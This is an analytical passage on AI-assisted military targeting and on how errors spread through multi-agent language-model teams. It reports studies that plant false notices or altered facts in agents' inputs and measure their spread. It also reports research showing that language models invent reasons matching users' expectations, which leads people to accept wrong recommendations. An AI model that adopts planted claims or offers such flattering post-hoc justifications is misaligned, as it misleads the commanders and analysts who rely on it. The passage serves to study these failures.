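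The correction was still slow. Three days after the Kabul strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous" and said it had killed an Islamic State facilitator, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The Pentagon later called the strike a "tragic mistake".

### Would more time have helped?

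Said warned several times against drawing general lessons from the strike, which he called "very unique." According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, his reason was that the team had worked in a compressed time frame and under a high threat. On this view, Kabul was also a case of too little time, because eight hours is short for learning how a stranger normally lives and everyone expected an attack soon.

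This argument has some merit. With several days of video, analysts might have seen Ahmadi go to work each morning and come home each evening. The continued absence of an attack would eventually have counted against the theory too. But waiting would have been dangerous if the car had held a bomb, and people who had already mistaken containers for explosives might have mistaken a daily routine for reconnaissance. Kabul also seems less unusual than Said suggested, because observers in the 2017 strike had mistaken a way of driving for evidence of hostility.

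More time would have helped more reliably in Tehran. Within a few minutes, the operator would have been able to tell the airliner from a cruise missile, because a missile would have hit something and the airliner would have kept climbing and flown on. Another minute might also have allowed his message to get through. He could not have waited much longer than that if the target had been a missile, so the better opportunity to catch the error came before the airliner took off. The misalignment was the same in every direction and did not grow, so comparing the screen with one aircraft whose position the crew knew would have revealed the full error. On Iran's account, the crew had over an hour after the move to switch on the radar and make this comparison.

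A comparison that simple would not have exposed the error in Kabul, because the instruments were accurate. The strike team needed someone with the authority and information to argue that the driver was an ordinary man at work. Without such a person, more hours of surveillance would have given the analysts more ordinary acts to misread. The Pentagon later set up civilian-protection teams (see the section on the Minab strike).

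## Machine learning in military targeting, from 2017

The analysts in Kabul watched one car for eight hours. But elsewhere, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock with no one reviewing the footage, because the military had more cameras than trained analysts, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software search the video.

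Project Maven began with six people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. By 2026 Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of the project, was helping American forces choose targets and order strikes in the war with Iran.

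### From a video frame to a strike

Maven detects objects using computer-vision models, which learn to recognise them from labelled examples. Training one model can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The trained model examines each frame of a video and marks anything that resembles the objects it has learned to recognise.

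American forces tried early models in Somalia from December 2017. As Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the models' marks on the video flickered because a model would recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The models also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The Maven team sent someone who knew the analysts' work to help adjust the software. The shape of the marks also mattered, because a solid blob could hide a weapon on a person's shoulder that an outlined box would leave visible.

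The next stage combines these detections with other information on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, including radar, satellites and intercepted signals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts had previously spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes as open to error. A single map should therefore reduce copying mistakes, but it does not correct errors in the original sources.

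Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, then help interpret the picture. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and suggest what an enemy intends. Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a system could learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones.

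A justification drafted by the same system that ranked the target is not an independent check on the ranking. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that language models invent reasons that match what users expect, and that these explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

Once an operator selects a target, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the operator can watch the effects through the same platform, which can also store the damage assessment. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East. Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final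 decision to shoot, and that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

### How accurate the detections are

The public accuracy figures come from different models and tests. The earliest is from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Another is from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept.

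| System and conditions | Share correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, Middle East, a week into trials in December 2017 | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| First Maven models, new terrain and uncertain conditions | Under 30%, at times under 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
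| Experimental Air Force targeting software, 2021 | About 25% | Military Times |
| Maven overall, figures published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Military Times |
| Maven in bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Under 30% | Military Times |

The tests may have covered different objects and conditions, so the fall from 80% in 2017 to 60% in 2024 does not show that Maven got worse. The figures also do not separate objects the software missed from objects it mislabelled, although missing a truck and labelling a bus as a truck lead to very different mistakes. They are old by AI standards, and CSIS says that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

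The drop in the Philippines is more informative because it involves the same models in two places. They had learned to pick out people against dusty yellow ground and then had to find them against green jungle.

More dangerously, the software in the Air Force test reported 90% confidence when it was right about 25% of the time. The stated odds of being right were 9 to 1 in favour and the actual odds were 3 to 1 against, an overstatement by a factor of 27. An officer who set the software to show only detections above 80% confidence would have filtered out few of the mistakes. The general who described the test said the software failed because it had been trained on the wrong data.

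### More targets, more errors

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an official who also credited language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these figures suggest a starting point of around 100 targets a day.

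Processing a target does not mean striking it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, but the total of about 12,000 that Manson gave in early April averages roughly 300 a day.

If the error rate stays the same, five times as many targets means five times as many errors. The number of errors that get past review can grow by much more if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose 5% of proposed targets are wrong, and 20 analysts each have ten hours a day to review them. In this table, the shares of wrong targets that the analysts catch are assumptions, chosen to show what happens when reviewers have to hurry.

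| Targets a day | Wrong targets | Review time for each | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 hours | 90% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 12 minutes | 80% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 2.4 minutes | 40% | 150 |

Targets increase 50-fold and uncaught errors 300-fold. At the highest volume, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3% to bring uncaught errors back to ten a day.

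This calculation assumes that faster processing leads to more targets in total. If an army has a fixed list of 5,000 targets, finishing it in one day instead of five does not by itself add errors. Speed could prevent some, since information would have less time to go out of date. But the army would also have less time to learn from its first mistakes before repeating them.

Staffing has not kept pace with the number of targets. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders now hope that a unit will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a staff of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision if only one person looked at it.

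Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little indication of why it had flagged each target.

### Lavender

The most serious allegations about hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% correct, and then received permission to use the list widely. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

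If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The reported check would have caught few of these errors. It could reveal that a woman was now using a militant's phone, but not that a man had inherited the phone or shared the militant's name.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

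The dispute is partly about how officers used the output, and their practice may have changed during the war. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli officers supervised their targeting systems closely before October 2023 and much less afterwards. A list with a 10% error rate might be reasonable as a starting point for an investigation but indefensible as the basis for a bombing. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would help to establish how they used the list, but the Israeli military has not published them.

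### A vehicle near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance covered the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

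A passenger named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, the software made no obvious mistake, because a vehicle was approaching a raid. The error came afterwards, when somebody judged the vehicle to be a threat. No public evidence shows whether the software contributed to that judgement, but without the detection nobody would have had to make the judgement. A better detector can therefore give people more chances to misinterpret what it finds. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters, however, the detection might have saved soldiers' lives.

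### Before and after in Somalia

The same investigation, published by The Intercept and Airwars in November 2026, also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
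| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a difference this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

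American policy also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". The declaration lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2019). Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special operations in Africa until that June, said the change led to strikes that would not have happened before. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that American forces could now target anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas previously they had to show a threat to the United States. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

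The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules while the "after" period has only loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the "after" period would be fairer but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

Manson's account gives another reason to doubt that Maven caused much of the increase. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first models, which remained unreliable for years. The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim such a benefit, but these figures could not have shown a modest benefit either.

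The choice of Somalia suggests how the military weighed the risks. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) reports that Maven's integration lead called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson says the team went there partly because a failure would cause less trouble, though a failure that caused little trouble for the Pentagon could still have killed people.

### What tired analysts miss

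Supporters argue that these systems prevent mistakes. Trajectory Magazine points out that labelling video is tedious and leads to burnout and errors from fatigue, and that software can do the routine part while people concentrate on harder questions. CSIS says that Maven Smart System can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that the technology was critical to protecting civilians.

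Their best example also comes from Somalia, where a Maven model marked a person hiding in bushes during a tense live operation. No analyst had seen the person. The man whose job was to promote Maven there had stopped believing it would work, but this changed his mind.

The argument is persuasive for detection, since software does not lose concentration late in a long shift, but it is weaker for the judgements that follow. The published evidence for Maven Smart System covers how fast a unit works and how few people it needs, but does not measure how often the unit picked the wrong target. Human analysts were also more accurate than the software in the 2024 figures, though an analyst working with the software might do better than either alone.

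### The triage trap

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, thinks the main danger comes before the commander makes any choice. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a pattern in which software determines which options reach the commander. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software shows only one "best" target, which the commander can only approve or reject.

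The two problems need different remedies. Teaching commanders to be sceptical can help with automation bias, but a commander who doubts the target on the screen still can't see the ones the software left out. Talbert wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations, alternative targets and their own uncertainty, even when this takes longer. He makes an exception for missile defence, where a delay of a few seconds can be fatal.

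His own example comes from a training exercise in which his team played the enemy and used software to monitor a hotel's cameras. A trainee from the opposing team left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The software did not recognise the trainee and moved that camera's video down the list. Another sensor later suggested that the trainee had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and spotted a distinctive uneven walk. The analyst could still find the video because the software had only demoted it, but without the second sensor the trainee would probably have escaped notice.

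Talbert's argument also counts against the older methods, because they hid options too. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Some filter is unavoidable, and analysts miss everything in the videos they don't watch. Software may well be a better filter than chance or a tired analyst. But its omissions are more systematic, so an enemy can learn to exploit them, and a short ranked list can look more complete than a set of unwatched videos.

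### The fragility trap

In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2021) warn of a "fragility trap", in which handing command functions to AI improves performance in familiar situations but makes catastrophic failure more likely in unfamiliar ones. Their argument concerns whole campaigns more than single targets.

A model learns a simplified map of the world from past data. It places a new kind of event in the nearest category it knows, such as "probable attack", and may do so with high confidence. The events that matter most to a military command, such as the outbreak of a major war, are so rare that the data contain few useful examples. An enemy will also try to do something unexpected. Simulated wars can supply more data, but they reflect their designers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight. Frequent retraining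 does not solve the problem if the new data have the same gaps.

Simpson and colleagues ask whether an army should automate decisions to use deadly force based on predictions made with 99% confidence, if errors in the remaining 1% could be irreversible. Even if the 99% figure is accurate, a system that makes 69 such decisions has an even chance of getting at least one wrong. In a new situation, the true error rate could be far higher, as it was in the Air Force test.

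The drop in accuracy from Afghanistan to the Philippines supports the milder part of this argument, that models do worse in new surroundings, but it does not show that commands collapse as a result. People can notice the decline and respond. When changing weather made an algorithm less reliable, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed and worked with its developers to improve it. Human commanders also struggle with surprises, so a fair test would compare their performance with that of the models.

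Talbert disagrees with Simpson and colleagues about where the risk is greatest. Simpson and colleagues consider it safer to use AI to interpret sensor data than to make decisions, partly because people add context and partly because several specialised algorithms are unlikely to miss the same thing. Talbert thinks the commander loses the choice during interpretation. The argument about several algorithms also holds only if their errors are independent, and the panels of AI models in the first section made many of the same mistakes.

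### Records that could settle the disagreement

These three views lead to different predictions, so the right records could test them. Probasco and colleagues recommend that militaries routinely log how they use decision-support systems and how well the systems work, and that they document harmful incidents and publish at least some of the reports.

Researchers could test whether AI prevents mistakes by giving analysts archived video in which the true identity of each object is known, and randomly assigning half the analysts to use the software. The researchers should count civilians labelled as fighters as well as fighters missed, and compare results from the first hour of a shift with those from the last.

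Testing for the triage trap requires the material the software rejected. Independent analysts could examine a random sample of this material and count the important items. A military could also give one group of commanders the software's shortlist and another group the full set of candidates, then see whether the second group chose different targets or decided against a strike more often.

The useful measurements for the fragility trap are a system's accuracy and stated confidence in places and situations that the developers kept out of training, and the time people took to notice a decline. If confidence fell along with accuracy, operators would at least have a warning.

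Data from real strikes would be more convincing than any exercise, but they would have to cover strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement. Detecting a rise in the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in five would take roughly 680 strikes in each group, far more than Airwars could count in Somalia. The US military struck more than 12,000 targets in the first weeks of the Iran war, so it may already have enough data.

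## Experiments on errors passing through several people and models, 2010–2026

Militaries have published few records of how an error moved through their software and staff. In a laboratory, researchers can build the whole chain, introduce an error at a known point and measure it at every later stage. They have done this with people, with trained programs and more recently with teams of language models. In some experiments a single error reached every member of the team, while in others errors shrank by about a third along the way.

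### One mistake leads to another

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University published an early mathematical result on how errors lead to further errors, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car, so the system learns what the expert does in the situations the expert gets into. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. After a small steering mistake, the system is in a position that the recordings barely cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

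Suppose the system errs with an average probability of *e* per step in situations the expert would meet, the task has *T* steps, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the total penalty. If a mistake affected only its own step, the expected penalty would be at most *e* × *T*. Ross and Bagnell proved that when mistakes can affect later steps, the limit rises to *e* × *T*². With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 50, the limit rises from 0.5 to 25, which is half the maximum penalty for the task.

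The number of steps is squared because adding steps creates more chances for a mistake and leaves more later steps for each mistake to affect. Whether the actual figure gets near 25 depends on when the mistakes happen and whether the system can recover.

| Assumption | Expected cost over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| A mistake spoils only its own step | 0.5 |
| A mistake spoils at most five steps | At most 2.5 |
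| The risk is 1% at every step, and the system never recovers | 10.9 |
| All the risk falls on the first step, and the system never recovers | 25 |

In the last row, the system has a 50% chance of erring at the first step and makes no new mistakes later, so its error rate still averages 1% per step. The worst case is therefore an early error with no recovery. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by training the system on the situations its own choices lead to, so that it also learns how to recover from its errors.

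The bound describes the worst case rather than the typical one, and it matters less in a short chain. For the five stages of the depot example in the first section, the two limits would be 0.05 and 0.25. The square becomes important when a system makes many choices in a row and each choice affects what it sees next, as when software steers a camera for hours.

### A bias that passes from people to a machine and back

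Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot of University College London followed an error from people into a machine and back into people. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in December 2024, reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people briefly saw twelve faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. An unbiased judge would have answered "more sad" half the time.

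| Stage | Share of answers that were "more sad" | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% | 3 |
| AI trained on that group's answers | 65% | 15 |
| New group of people, before seeing the AI's answers | 50% | 0 |
| The same new group, while working with the AI | 56% | 6 |

The machine amplified the bias about fivefold, and a simple calculation suggests why. A program that learned nothing from the pictures would match human answers most often by always choosing "more sad", so a share of 53% in its training data would become 100% in its output. A program that learns only part of what the pictures show will tend to fall between 53% and 100%.

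The new group absorbed only part of the machine's bias, because people changed their answer only about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them. They started with no bias but still ended up with about twice as much as the first group. Many participants did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot found significantly less amplification when people interacted only with other people. An accurate AI, by contrast, improved people's judgements.

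This experiment ran the loop only once, without training a second AI on the new group's answers, so it does not show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. Even one round could matter in targeting if an army trains software on its analysts' past labels and then has new analysts learn the job beside that software. If the old labels leaned slightly towards "hostile", the new analysts could come to lean further that way, even if nobody had entered a false record.

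### How a claim spreads among agents

An agent is a language model with instructions, a task and often some tools, such as a web search. In a team of agents, one might plan, another write and a third review, and each reads text that others have produced. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe how a false claim moves through such a team with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics:

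*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* states or relies on the claim in round *t*. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, a fraction δ of which drop it each round. The second covers agents that don't yet hold it. Each agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads passes the claim on with probability β if *j* holds it. The product ∏ is the probability that none of these agents passes it on.

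For five agents who all read one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, an agent that reads messages from one colleague with the false claim has a 37% chance of adopting it. The chance is 60% with two such colleagues and 84% with four. If one agent starts with the claim, the equation predicts that the claim will reach 49% of the team after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. In the experiment, it had reached about 98% of the team by the fifth round.

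The equation counts each colleague who repeats the claim as a separate chance to pass it on, even if they all got it from the same source. The air defence crew in the first section made the same mistake. The good fit suggests that repetition helps text travel through a team of agents. It is weaker evidence about belief, because Xie and colleagues estimated these values by counting the agents that repeated a meaningless code word, which an agent can copy without being misled about anything.

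They also derive a warning rule from the equation. A claim should grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself and is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. For five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4, so the rule compares 1.48 with 0.025 and predicts rapid growth. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth. Yet in the same experiment, the claim reached 92% of the agents in a one-way chain. The rule predicts growth only when there is feedback, but an error can travel from one end of a decision chain to the other without it.

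In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used a meaningful claim. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions, and ran teams of three or four agents on six widely used frameworks (software packages for organising teams of agents). In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, the average adoption rate was 89%.

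Several of these teams included a reviewer, but this made little difference. Like the reviewers in the first section who saw only the faulty record, these agents had no information showing that the notice was out of date.

There was also more work to undo when somebody intervened later. The false notice had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work when the intervention came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the affected work produced before the intervention, so it was bound to rise with time. It does not show whether the agents would accept the correction.

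### Where the error enters

In two of the frameworks, a supervising agent assigns work to the others and collects their results. When Xie and colleagues gave the outdated notice to the supervisor, it spread to the whole team, but when they gave it to one of the workers, it mostly went no further.

| Framework | Spread when the supervisor had the error | Spread when a worker had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
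| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

The figures for workers are surprisingly low. If they count agents, as in the earlier experiment, one worker adopting the notice would account for 25% in a team of four. The worker must often have failed to adopt the notice, or the supervisor may not have given that worker anything to do. In either case, the comparison between supervisor and worker partly reflects how often each one sent messages.

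In a targeting staff, a shared database or the software that combines every source on one map might fill the supervisor's role. A single drone operator's error has to pass through that central point to reach most of the staff, but an error that starts there reaches everyone at once.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference more directly. Teams of agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. The experimenters made a small, fluent change to the material, such as to a name, date or quantity, and compared each team's answers with and without it. In one condition, every agent that received the shared material got the altered version, and in the other only one agent did.

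Average accuracy across six ways of organising the team fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all agents received it. The shared error did more damage for every model and every way of organising the team. The size of the drop also depended on how the team was organised. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a team where all agents exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that revised its answers after feedback.

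This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of a shared-source error. The same teams received the same kind of false fact, but in one condition some agents still had the correct version, and in the other none did. The second condition also gave the altered text to more agents, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from misleading more agents and how much from losing the last correct version. Giving the error to all but one member of a team would help to separate the two.

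Yu and colleagues also asked whether tests on individual agents can predict how a whole team will respond. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, multiplied these responses along every route through the team, and added the results. If three agents in a chain each pass on 80% of a change, 51% of it remains at the end. If each enlarges the change by 20%, it grows to 173% of its original size. The full method does the same calculation for four kinds of error at once and allows one kind to cause another, as when a factual error in the input leads to an irrelevant answer.

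These predictions ranked the conditions in nearly the right order of severity, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler formula that related the first input directly to the final output had a correlation of 0.47. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted size of a change was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, only slightly better than the simpler formula's 0.25 to 0.26. The AI model that scored the changes had also received details of the planted error, which could have influenced its scores even though it was instructed not to treat them as evidence. The method may be useful for finding the weakest arrangement, but a commander could not use it to predict how large an error to expect.

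### When later agents improve the answer

For the main experiment in *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked models about ten subjects, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They followed the mistakes the models made on their own and planted none. Each later agent in a chain saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. The experiment had 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three.

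A scoring system split each answer into single factual claims, compared them with reference facts and had an AI judge assess them. In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The amplification factor, which is the last score divided by the first, was about 0.64. A factor below 1 means that the chain reduced errors on balance. But factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

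The history of individual claims helps to explain this. From one agent to the next, agents corrected 35% of the claims, made 19% less wrong, left 21% as wrong as before, and made 7% worse. They deleted 11%, and spoiled or needlessly removed about 4% that had been right. Deleting claims can lower the error score while also removing true information. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, four of them unsupported. If the next agent drops two unsupported claims and one true one, the unsupported share falls from 40% to 29%, but the answer also loses a true claim.

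The error score may also have fallen partly because LLaMA-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims whatever its position in the chain. The averages by model and by position match exactly, which shows that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the three-agent chains.

Jamshidi and colleagues also ran three-agent chains in other orders, which makes it possible to check this. GPT-5.3 scored 0.422 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, a drop of about 0.09. The total fall in the main experiment was 0.15, so roughly three-fifths of it may have come from reading earlier answers and the rest from finishing with a different model. Later agents seem to correct errors, though less than the headline figures suggest.

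The agents in the chain improved the answers without any new source of facts. A single model that could look up documents scored 0.352 for error and 0.815 for factual accuracy, both higher than the chain's scores. An agent can remove doubtful-looking claims by rereading an answer, but with a document it can also find out what is true.

### What a factor of 17 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report the largest amplification factor in this research in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web searches, software repairs and planning in Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same total limit on the text it could use for reasoning. The last column below gives each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

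| Arrangement | Who compares the agents' work | Amplification factor | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | Nobody | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | The agents | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus debate | The coordinator and the agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Coordinator only | The coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

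Kim and colleagues define the factor of 17.2 as the extra computing work that results from coordination failures, and estimate it from records of the text that the agents produced. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Kim and colleagues put the ordinary ratio of failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the averages in the table imply.

The definition is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Independent agents have the largest factor, even though they never communicate and the study's error classification records no coordination failures for them.

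The factor did not predict performance well either. Kim and colleagues used data from 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement to fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each property of a team contributes to its success. The link between the factor and success was far from significant (*p* = 0.658); chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about two-thirds of the time. A larger factor was associated with worse results on tasks that one agent already did well (*p* = 0.022), but this finding was no longer significant after a correction for testing 19 properties at once.

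That is weak evidence that errors do not spread. The study assigned each arrangement a single factor for all tasks, so the regression had only five different values and could hardly separate the factor's effect from other differences between the arrangements. For example, the debating agents had a much higher factor than the coordinated team but completed slightly more tasks.

In the three arrangements that included a comparison of the agents' work, factual errors were on average 22.7% less frequent than with a single agent. With independent agents, they were 4.6% more frequent. The independent agents did not check one another's work, and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so no step could catch errors.

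The kind of task mattered more than the factor. A coordinated team completed 63% of the financial tasks, compared with 35% for one agent, because its members could study company filings, news and operations separately. On the planning tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, while a team divided the recipe, the stock check and the crafting among different agents and spent much of its budget on messages about them. Much of the loss came from this communication, not from growing errors.

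### Why the results differ

The four studies tested different errors under different conditions, which may be why they appear to disagree about whether a chain of models amplifies or reduces an error.

| Study | Source of the error | What later agents could check it against | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Planted in one agent's instructions | Messages from other agents | Agents that adopted the claim |
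| Yu and colleagues | Planted in the material of one agent or all | The correct text, if any agent still had it | Correct final answers |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Their general knowledge | Unsupported claims and factual accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Tools such as web searches and software tests | Extra work and completed tasks |

The most important difference is probably whether a later agent could recognize the error. If one model makes a mistake about photosynthesis, the next may have learned the right answer in training, but it can't have learned there which data source a fictional team uses this week. Even a capable agent that reads the outdated notice therefore has no reason to doubt it. This could explain most of the gap between a claim that reached every agent and an error score that fell by a third.

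Planted errors also differ from natural ones because researchers write them to be plausible and put them where an agent will use them. A natural mistake may contradict something else in the same answer, which gives a reviewer a clue. But natural mistakes can be harder to catch when several models make the same one, as often happened in the panels of AI judges described in the first section.

The measures also differ, and two of them can move in opposite directions for the same team. If every agent repeated a false notice that had no bearing on the final answer, coverage would be 100% but accuracy would not change. A team could also confine the error to the one agent that writes the answer and still get it wrong. Comparing 17.2, 0.64 and 100% on one scale would therefore be a mistake.

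### Older and newer models

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues used three versions of GPT-5, three Google Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Jamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and Yu and colleagues used three open Qwen models. Xie and colleagues compared frameworks rather than models.

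Better models answered more accurately but showed little sign of resisting a shared error. Before the experimenters altered the text, the largest Qwen model had the highest accuracy in every arrangement. When all its agents received the error, its teams' accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points, more than the average for the three models. A model that usually answers correctly has more correct answers to lose, and a model that is good at using its documents will also use a false one effectively.

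Kim and colleagues tried their formula on newer models that they had not used to fit it. On a set of web searches, it predicted teams' success rates to within about six percentage points on average. This suggests that their findings about which arrangements work may hold for newer models for a while, but the result does not show whether errors spread less among those models.

Their most reliable finding is that extra agents helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. As models improve, single agents will reach that rate on more kinds of tasks, and there will be less reason to add agents to raise the success rate. An extra agent could still be useful for checking the first agent's work, provided it can consult something the first did not use.

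### From answering questions to choosing targets

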